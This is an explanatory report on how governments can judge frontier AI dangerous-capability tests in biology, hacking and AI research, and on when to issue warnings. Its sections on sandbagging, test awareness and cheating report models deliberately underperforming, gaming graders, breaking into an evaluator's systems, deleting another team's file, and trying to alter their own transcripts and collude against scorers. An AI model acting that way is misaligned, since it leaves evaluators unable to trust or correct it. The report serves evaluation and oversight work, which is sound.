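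The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On growing cells alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI making success less likely) to 2.6.

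The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the comparison lost most of its statistical power. If AI had really doubled the odds of finishing, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect nearly two-thirds of the time.

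The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A determined attacker would presumably practise more. But a real attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the researchers did for the participants.

The other limitation is the models used. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got access to GPT-5 partway through. By December 2026 these models were well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. Trials are generally slow to provide warning. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after the laboratories had released newer models.

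RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a comparable trial for hacking. AISI commissioned the trial, in which 157 people below expert level attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial ended three months before AISI first saw a model complete one of its simulated network attacks.

### What the laboratories concluded about biology in 2026

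Since the best trial covers old models, current judgements about biology combine several weaker kinds of evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models it launched on 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biological and chemical capability. At that level, a model can give novices meaningful help towards making a known threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate groups of tests for High and Critical, and a third for information only. This is good practice for a warning system because a foreign institute can see which results are meant to determine the rating.

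In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached its threshold for known weapons. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic had already called this second judgement "much less clear" for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

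SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. Its most important finding was that an early version, with the external filters off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, the checks meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout.

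Some of this seems to conflict with the laboratory trial, where AI made no significant difference to novices. This may be because the models are newer. But OpenAI and Anthropic are also making a cautious judgement about what a model could do, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what people did. A government that receives a warning about biology should ask whether it is based on a judgement of this kind or on a measured result.

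### Long attacks on simulated networks

Evaluators can come closer to a realistic test of hacking without human participants, because a model can carry out the whole attack itself. AISI used to rely largely on "capture-the-flag" challenges, self-contained puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. These mostly test one skill at a time. A cyber range requires a model to combine skills over many steps, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes. Evaluators score the model by how many attacks it completes and, for incomplete attacks, how many steps it reached.

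The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July shows how the average step a weaker model reaches can reveal progress long before the model can finish. CAISI reported that on The Last Ones, the 32-step range, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is a rougher measure, because its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

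CAISI also combines results from many tests into one scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For example, that gain would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to 91% (odds of 10 to 1). The scale allows comparisons between models that took different tests, but its reliability depends on those tests. CAISI used only ExploitBench to place Kimi K3 on the scale, so it gave the model's position a wider margin of error.

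The newest result for frontier models comes from Zero Energy, a network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps and whose design the NCSC reviewed. Both Astra models compromised the network in every run they completed. Constantin reports that both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before on its ranges. AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical.

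Two features of the test inflated the models' results. Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The lack of defenders is the more serious problem. A security team that noticed an intruder in the first hour could disconnect machines and change passwords. No published range result shows how a model would cope with that.

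AISI's trend figures are more reliable than any single result because they draw on many models. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate assumes an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. An attacker who accepts a 20% success rate could use the same models for longer tasks.

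Openly downloadable models trail the leading American models by a few months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had hacking abilities similar to those of an American model from February. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, December 2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model, whose weights became public in November, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. If the pattern holds, other countries have perhaps four to seven months after the first American result before anyone can download an equivalent model.

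### AI that does AI research

The main laboratories' safety frameworks track automated AI research alongside weapons and hacking, even though it harms nobody directly. They do so because if models take over much of the work of improving models, progress may speed up in every field at once, leaving less time between a warning and a dangerous model. Some forecasters go further and describe a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software ever faster, even without more chips.

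Existing tests measure well whether a model can write code and run experiments. Researchers also need to decide which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is designed to measure this second ability, which it calls experimental research taste. The model under test plays a researcher who may only describe experiments and interpret results. A separate coding model, the same one in every run, runs the experiments, so the tested model can't score well just by being good at programming.

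There are eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task with the same coding model and budget, and the best attempt set the standard. The main score is a ratio:

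compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needs to reach a given result ÷ chip-hours the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a result that the model reaches in 20, the model scores 2.

The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored a multiplier of 2.3 and cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Because there were only eight tasks, the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn put more trust in the trend than in this single score. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final result, ignoring speed, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Two governments could therefore look at the same runs and disagree about whether AI research is speeding up, depending on which measure their agreement uses.

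The tasks are also tidier than real research, with a single chip and a clear score that comes back quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation between runs. None of the 540 submissions the researchers classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, which may be the hardest part of a scientist's job.

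A model can match experts on a test and still fall short of a company's threshold. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers, and had not accelerated progress enough to cross the threshold that way either. In November, OpenAI used a different threshold and rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol as below that level.

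Jaffe and Sherburn also fed their trend into a published model of AI progress, which moved the model's median date for superhuman AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that large-scale research inside a laboratory will follow the same trend as small tasks on one chip.

### When models reach the top of the scale

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. It may still show that a model has passed a threshold, but not by how much.

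One run of a test may not distinguish between models that can do nearly all of its tasks. If a model has an even chance on each of 41 equally difficult tasks, a second model 800 points higher on CAISI's scale would have a 99% chance on each and would get full marks about two times in three. A third model, 400 points higher again, would have ten times the second model's odds of success on each task and would get full marks 96% of the time. Evaluators who ran the test once would probably see 41 out of 41 for both stronger models and conclude that they were equal.

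Within a matter of weeks, ExploitBench could no longer measure further progress. In July 2026 the best American models took full control of the target on about 20 of its 41 tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model, released in early September, scored 100%. The model scored 39% on a version of the test rebuilt without historical flaws, which leaves room to measure improvement. The older flaws may have been easier, or the model may have learned about them in training.

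AISI's ranges have had the same problem. When an Anthropic model completed both of AISI's earlier ranges in the spring, The Decoder noted that the jump in capability had also made forecasts unreliable. A newer range, Zero Energy, was meant to leave room to measure further progress, but models solved it the first time AISI tried it. If AISI's February trend held, the length of task that models can handle more than doubled during the five months it took to build the range. Evaluators who design a test around today's models should therefore expect it to be out of date by the time they finish.

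Time and cost can still distinguish models when success rates no longer do. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, nearly three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra and about two and a half times the cost. That difference would matter to an attacker, but it doesn't show whether either model could beat a harder network. TasteVal addresses saturation by using continuous scores and tasks whose best possible results are far beyond what the experts achieved, so scores can keep rising after a model overtakes the experts. Irregular's unsolved Elite challenges also leave room to measure progress in hacking.

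Saturation damages a warning system most when it affects the cheap, easy tests. These tests are useful mainly because a model that fails them needs no further testing, and fewer new models now fail. Evaluators then have to rely on red-teaming and trials, which take longer and which few institutes can afford to repeat.

| Domain | Best current test | Latest result | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
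| Biology: help for novices | Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without (models from mid-2025) | The effect of 2026 models and of skilled use; obtaining materials; a complete project from start to finish |
| Biology: novel weapons | Expert red-teaming | Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 below its threshold, with some uncertainty | Whether other experts, or the same ones with more time, would get further |
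| Hacking | Zero Energy, by AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | Performance against active defenders; how far the model is beyond the test |
| AI research | TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn | Opus 5.5 reached experts' results with 2.3 times less computing | Choosing problems; large-scale research; work without a clear score |

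## Why a test can give the wrong answer

A test can miss a dangerous ability that a model has, or indicate one that it lacks. If testers miss an ability, no warning goes out. If they report one that isn't there, governments waste money and effort, and after a few false alarms they will take the next warning less seriously. Chance contributes to both errors, and repeating a test reduces its effect, but repetition doesn't correct errors caused by bad test design.

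### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Tests most often miss an ability because of weak elicitation, meaning that testers did too little to bring out what the model can do. A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs software, often called scaffolding, that lets it run programs, read the results and try again. Better scaffolding can raise a model's score without any change to the model.

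Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* illustrates how far scores can move. Its Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

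The testers had also improved the set-up in the meantime. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, they ran the models in developers' everyday coding tools and let them operate graphical programs. They allowed up to 24 hours of computing per project, and a second agent criticised the first agent's work so that the first could revise it. The testers would have to run the old models in the new set-up to find out how much of the sixfold rise came from better models. A government that saw a similar jump on a hacking test would want the same comparison, because people may already be using the old models.

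A test can also miss a capability if it allows too few attempts. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If 30% was its true success rate, a tester who ran the attack once would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail. Someone who could try ten times against an unmonitored network would have a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

Computing time has a similar effect. The models in AISI's comparison kept getting further through simulated attacks as they were given more of it, so any cap testers set also limits what they can discover.

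### Models that hold back

Sandbagging is when a model performs below its true ability in a test. A developer might arrange this to avoid the cost of extra safeguards, or the model might do it on its own.

Researchers have produced the second case on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the answers right when it had a reason to do well, but 34% when it had read that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Because the test was designed to provoke sandbagging, the result shows that a model could do it but gives no estimate of how often models do it in ordinary tests.

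Evidence from ordinary tests is thinner. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" for METR, and the answers increased METR's confidence that the measured abilities weren't misleading. An evaluator in this position depends on the developer for much of its evidence, which is a weakness if the developer is holding back.

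A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The score is the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

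A model that can answer this question when asked may not consider it otherwise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked without prompting that it might be in a test. That figure excludes cases in which the model recognised a test but did not mention it. Both measurements concern models that were more than a year old by December 2026, and later models may well be better at spotting a test.

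Test awareness probably distorts tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model that recognises a test can easily behave better than it otherwise would, but its ability score falls only if it also has some reason to fail. For warnings about hacking or weapons abilities, test awareness is therefore mainly a problem when the model also sandbags (deliberately underperforms).

### Leaked answers and cheating

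A score can also be too high because the test questions were in the model's training data, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra and ExploitBench.

A model can also find the answers during the test. In late 2025 CAISI searched its old test records for this and distinguished two problems. In "solution contamination", an agent uses information it wouldn't have in the real situation, such as a published walkthrough. In "grader gaming", it passes the automatic scoring without doing the task.

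On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 three times used an answer it found online to solve a puzzle, and OpenAI's older o3 did so once. On a set of 498 software repair tasks, o3 looked up the real fix twice, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five tasks with changes that didn't repair the fault. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Every model CAISI checked tried to guess at least one Cybench answer, and all the guesses were wrong.

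These numbers are small, but a few loopholes can change the score a lot on a short test. CAISI also looked at a set of 15 tasks, each worth almost seven percentage points, in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. Several models got the required effect some other way. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting the flaw, but instead flooded it with data until it stopped responding. The server did go down, but the score was wrong as a measure of skill at exploiting flaws.

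By mid-2026, cheating was a routine problem for evaluators. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. AISI counts as cheating any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. In one case, AISI had set up a test wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems. A security alert went off, and no damage followed.

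In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffolding. The test result was very hard to interpret because it depended heavily on how METR detected and handled the cheating.

Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 50 of 100 runs, fails in 20 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 50% if testers count cheating as failure, 80% if they miss it, and 71% if they discard those runs. Missing the cheating can overstate the model's ability, but counting it as failure can understate it, because the model might have solved some of the 30 tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available.

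The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times and does not publish its test items, so that they stay out of training data.

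Gray Swan's rates vary among models from one company, which fits AISI's finding that more capable models don't consistently cheat more. AISI thinks the details of training matter a good deal. Gray Swan's rates don't show how much cheating has inflated any score for dangerous abilities, because the scenarios involve everyday work. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using. The rates still suggest which models' scores need the closest checking.

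An agent that rarely cheats when tested alone may cheat more often in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing a cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejection gave limited protection, as 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat.

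Clearing the shared record between tasks didn't solve the problem either. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents without that experience. Evaluators who test teams of agents would do better to start each task with new agents.

### Tests that are tidier than real work

A model can earn a score without cheating that still overstates what it could do outside the test. The research group Epoch AI studied this gap by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

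One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes was a failure of elicitation. In a small experiment on other models, it set their compute limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the real tasks. A warning system that relied on the index alone would have missed this difference.

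Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons for the gap. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. In Epoch's trial, models did better when the task was clearly defined and worse when it required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

The gap between tests and real work should give a government little reassurance about hacking, but more about biology. An employer needs reliable work, while an attacker may need only one working attack from twenty attempts, and he finds out quickly which one works. In biology, a failed laboratory step can waste weeks and materials, and a novice may not know why it failed.

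### Abilities that change after the test

After a test, people may become able to do more with a model even if its weights stay the same, because somebody builds better scaffolding or computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing fell to a tenth, an attacker with the same budget could buy ten times as much, and based on AISI's figures, the same model would get noticeably further through a simulated attack.

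A model can change most after testing if its weights are public, because anyone can train it further. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers estimated how much this could matter by training the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High threshold. This is a sensible test to run before an irreversible release, but it covers only the training methods and data that OpenAI had in 2025.

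Time for such tests is limited because open models follow closed ones within months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the delay in hacking ability at six to seven months in October.

Developers also change models between testing and release. METR (2026) published observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they dated from 23 September and concerned an early version. By publication, METR had completed a separate assessment with much more inside information from Anthropic, and it referred readers to that assessment for its broader view.

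A useful warning therefore includes the model's set-up and the date of the test. "GPT-6.2 Astra can take over company networks" is too vague to act on. A better warning would say that in mid-November 2026, with its cyber safeguards off and nobody defending the network, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy range in 12 of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. These details let a recipient work out what would have to change before the result applied to a real hospital or bank.

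### Countermeasures and their limits

An elicitation standard would set a minimum effort for every test. It could require tools at least as good as those on sale, several attempts at each task, a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and a computing budget that rises until the score stops improving. Developers can help testers a great deal. For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version alongside the final one, and a guide to setting up its coding tool for outside testers. But a standard can only list techniques that people already know. No standard written when GPT-3 came out would have included asking the model to reason step by step.

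Further training can counter sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide abilities and then tried to recover them. A few good examples of the task were often enough to bring back the full ability. Recovery was less reliable without good examples, and testers may have none for abilities beyond those of human experts.

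Reading transcripts is the main defence against cheating. AISI uses an AI monitor to flag suspicious runs and has people review the transcripts behind its published results. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. AISI also asked the models directly about their attempted cheating. They called it wrong less than half the time, and sometimes acknowledged the action but said it was allowed.

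The written reasoning was often no better as evidence, because models frequently cheated without mentioning it. Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action in question. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

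Transcripts may also become less trustworthy as evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. The same agents also worked together to fool a test's scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators should store transcripts where the tested model cannot reach them. Careful review also takes time, and AISI worries that pressure to work fast could leave too little.

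Researchers can also examine the numerical activity inside a model as it works. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal patterns linked to recognising artificial situations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This is better evidence than the 13% of transcripts because it connects recognition with behaviour. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators seldom have. Suppressing one pattern may also disturb others, and failing to find a pattern for sandbagging doesn't show that none exists.

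Retesting on a schedule accounts for new tools and cheaper computing. It also provides a check on developers, who should explain why a model does far better in users' hands than it did before release. The number of models worth retesting keeps growing, though, so institutes will have to choose. Models with public weights should come first because they stay in circulation, even though they can't be recalled after a bad result.

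The easiest improvement is to report how much effort went into a test along with the score. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) reported that it had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A foreign government can use these details to decide how much weight to give the result.

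Such openness is far from universal. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI graded four benchmarks in October and found three flawed. It had too little information to judge four others.

### Can a test show that a capability is absent?

A sceptic can argue that tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. If a model takes over a network and the testers have ruled out cheating, it can take over that network. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor tools, stopped too early or tested a model that was holding back. However many times it fails, it might still succeed with a technique that nobody has thought of yet. On this view, a test that finds no dangerous capability is worse than no test, because it gives governments a false sense of safety.

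The logic is sound, but governments don't need proof that a capability is permanently absent. Attackers also have limited skill, money and time. If expert testers with good tools, no safeguards in the way and a larger budget than most criminals have can't get a model to do something, most criminals probably can't either, at least until the tools improve. METR reached a similarly modest conclusion about Mythos 5.2, judging it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

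Bounded claims depend on tests that the model still fails, and these are becoming expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists complete each task to establish how long people need would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR faces the same difficulty. Its November update on AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

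Sandbagging would undermine a bounded claim more directly, because extra testing doesn't help much if the model withholds the ability from every tester. Releasing the weights publicly also weakens the claim, since attackers then have years to work on a model that testers had for two weeks. A negative result should have an expiry date, and an early one if the model's weights are public. A well-checked positive result doesn't need one, because new tools won't remove an ability the model has already shown.

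## Deciding when the evidence justifies a warning

A warning based on weak evidence may be wrong, but waiting for better evidence may make it too late. An institute can do some of the arithmetic for this choice before it tests any model. The rest of the choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, and skill at testing models doesn't qualify anyone to decide that.

### What a string of failures rules out

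Suppose a model attacks a simulated network 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 14%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 14%. At a 14% chance per attempt, an attacker who tried ten times would get in at least once 78% of the time.

It takes about 300 straight failures to bring the upper limit on a model's success rate down to 1%. At $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which a national institute can afford. In biology, 300 runs would not be feasible, because one run can mean one volunteer spending eight weeks in a laboratory. The calculation also accounts only for chance, not for poor test design.

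### How often an alarm is right

Even a good test produces many false alarms when few models are dangerous. The numbers in this example are invented. An institute tests 1,000 models, of which 100 have crossed a threshold. It catches 80% of those, so it raises 80 correct alarms and misses 20 models. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, which adds 45 false alarms. Of its 125 alarms, 80 are right, or 64%. In general:

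share of alarms that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of tested models that have crossed), d is the share of crossings the test catches, and f is the share of harmless models it flags. The base rate matters as much as the quality of the test. With the same test, an alarm would be right 14% of the time if 1% of models had crossed, and 94% if half had. An institute should therefore take an alarm about the successor to a model that had already crossed more seriously than one about a small model from a new developer.

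Jackisch (2026) argues in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* that intelligence analysts often give base rates too little weight. He recommends starting from the base rate and moving towards the analyst's own judgement only as far as the evidence, the analyst's expertise and the predictability of the subject justify. For example, if the base rate is 10%, the analyst's own estimate is 60%, and these factors justify going halfway, the analyst would report 35%. With AI, the hard part is choosing which past cases to compare with. Few models have crossed a threshold like OpenAI's Critical, and each generation is more likely to have crossed it than the one before, so last year's base rate is probably too low.

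### Combining two institutes' results

A second institute can reduce either kind of mistake, but not both at once. Suppose two institutes have tests as good as the one above and make independent errors. Governments could issue a warning when either institute reports a crossing, or only when both do.

| Rule for the alarm | Crossings caught | Harmless models flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
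|---|---|---|---|
| One institute | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Either of two | 96% | 9.75% | 52% |
| Both of two | 64% | 0.25% | 97% |

Under the "either" rule, a crossing goes unreported only if both institutes miss it (20% × 20% = 4%). The "both" rule reduces false alarms to 0.25% of harmless models (5% × 5%), because both institutes would have to wrongly flag the same model, but it leaves more than a third of real crossings unreported.

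Governments could use each rule for a different purpose. A positive result from either institute would be enough to start closer testing and tell a few officials in confidence, but no one would ask a developer to delay a release unless both institutes agreed.

Real institutes would do worse than the table suggests, because they share methods. If both use the same tools and question set, they will probably misjudge the same models. Suppose that half of each institute's misses come from a shared cause, such as a prompting technique that neither knows. The "either" rule then misses about 11% of crossings instead of 4%. If the two always made the same mistakes, the second test would add nothing. A joint exercise such as AISI and CAISI's test of Kimi K3 should therefore count for less than two independent results. Governments want institutes to agree on methods so that they can trust each other's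 findings, but the institutes would catch more crossings if at least one tested differently.

### Where to put the warning line

How far the warning line should sit below the threshold depends on how much models will improve before a response is ready.

In the worst case, the best model scores just under the line in one round of tests. Developers keep improving their models until the next round, while officials decide whether to send an alert, and while the recipients prepare. At the end of all this, the best model must still be below the threshold. The testers may also have scored the model too low, which calls for an extra margin:

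warning line = threshold − growth rate × (test interval + decision time + response time) − measurement error

The Epoch Capabilities Index can illustrate how far below a threshold to set the warning line. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) came out. Scores for the best models have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 3 points. Suppose that institutes test every three months, officials take one month to decide and governments need four months to respond. At that rate, the best score would rise by 14 × 8/12, or about 9.3 points, in those eight months. Adding 3 points for error puts the warning line about 12 points below the threshold.

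Each month that governments cut from the process lets them raise the line by a little over a point, which reduces needless alerts. Testing each model as soon as it is ready, instead of every three months, would let them raise it by 3.5 points. Allowing one month for the decision may be optimistic, since METR's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers took 47 days to become public.

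Recent history offers a rough check. Suppose governments had set a threshold of 174, the score that *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. The warning line would have been just under 162, a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached on 23 April. On the trend, the remaining 12 points should have taken ten and a half months, but they took six and a half. That would have been enough for a month of deciding and four of preparing if testers had measured GPT-5.5 Pro straight away, but it might not have been if they had waited for a quarterly test. The check is rough because Epoch has since changed how it calculates the index, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains, so older and newer scores may not match exactly.

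A bigger problem is that the index measures general ability, not danger. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. That was within a point of the trend for its release date, so by this measure it was unremarkable. But it was also the first model to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed AISI's Zero Energy range every time, scored only four points lower.

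A single overall score also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind the older Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field, which could include virology. Governments would need a separate warning threshold for each danger, on a scale built from tests of that danger, and only hacking has anything close to such a scale.

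### Forecasting from trends

The growth rate in the formula comes from past models, and the formula works only if new models follow the same trend. Epoch fits a straight line through the models that held the record when they came out. It refits the line 500 times on resampled data and allows for the usual scatter of models around it, which gives a range for the next record. Using data from 1 September, this method predicted a score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range.

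A cautious institute could plan for the top of the range instead of the middle. For 1 January 2027, the top is about 6 points above the trend. Planning for it would put the warning line roughly 16 points below the threshold instead of 12. The alert would go out about three months earlier, but more alerts would turn out to be premature.

METR tracks progress in a different unit, the length of task that a model can complete, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It measures each task's difficulty by how long human experts take to do it. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes of human work, though models are usually several times faster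 than people on tasks they complete.

Time horizons grow by doubling, so the warning line is a fraction of the threshold:

warning line = threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days for its whole record and about 131 days for models since 2023. If governments regarded 40-hour hacking tasks as dangerous and wanted eight months of lead time, the slower rate would put the warning line at about 17 hours and the faster rate at about 11. Allowing for measurement error would lower it further.

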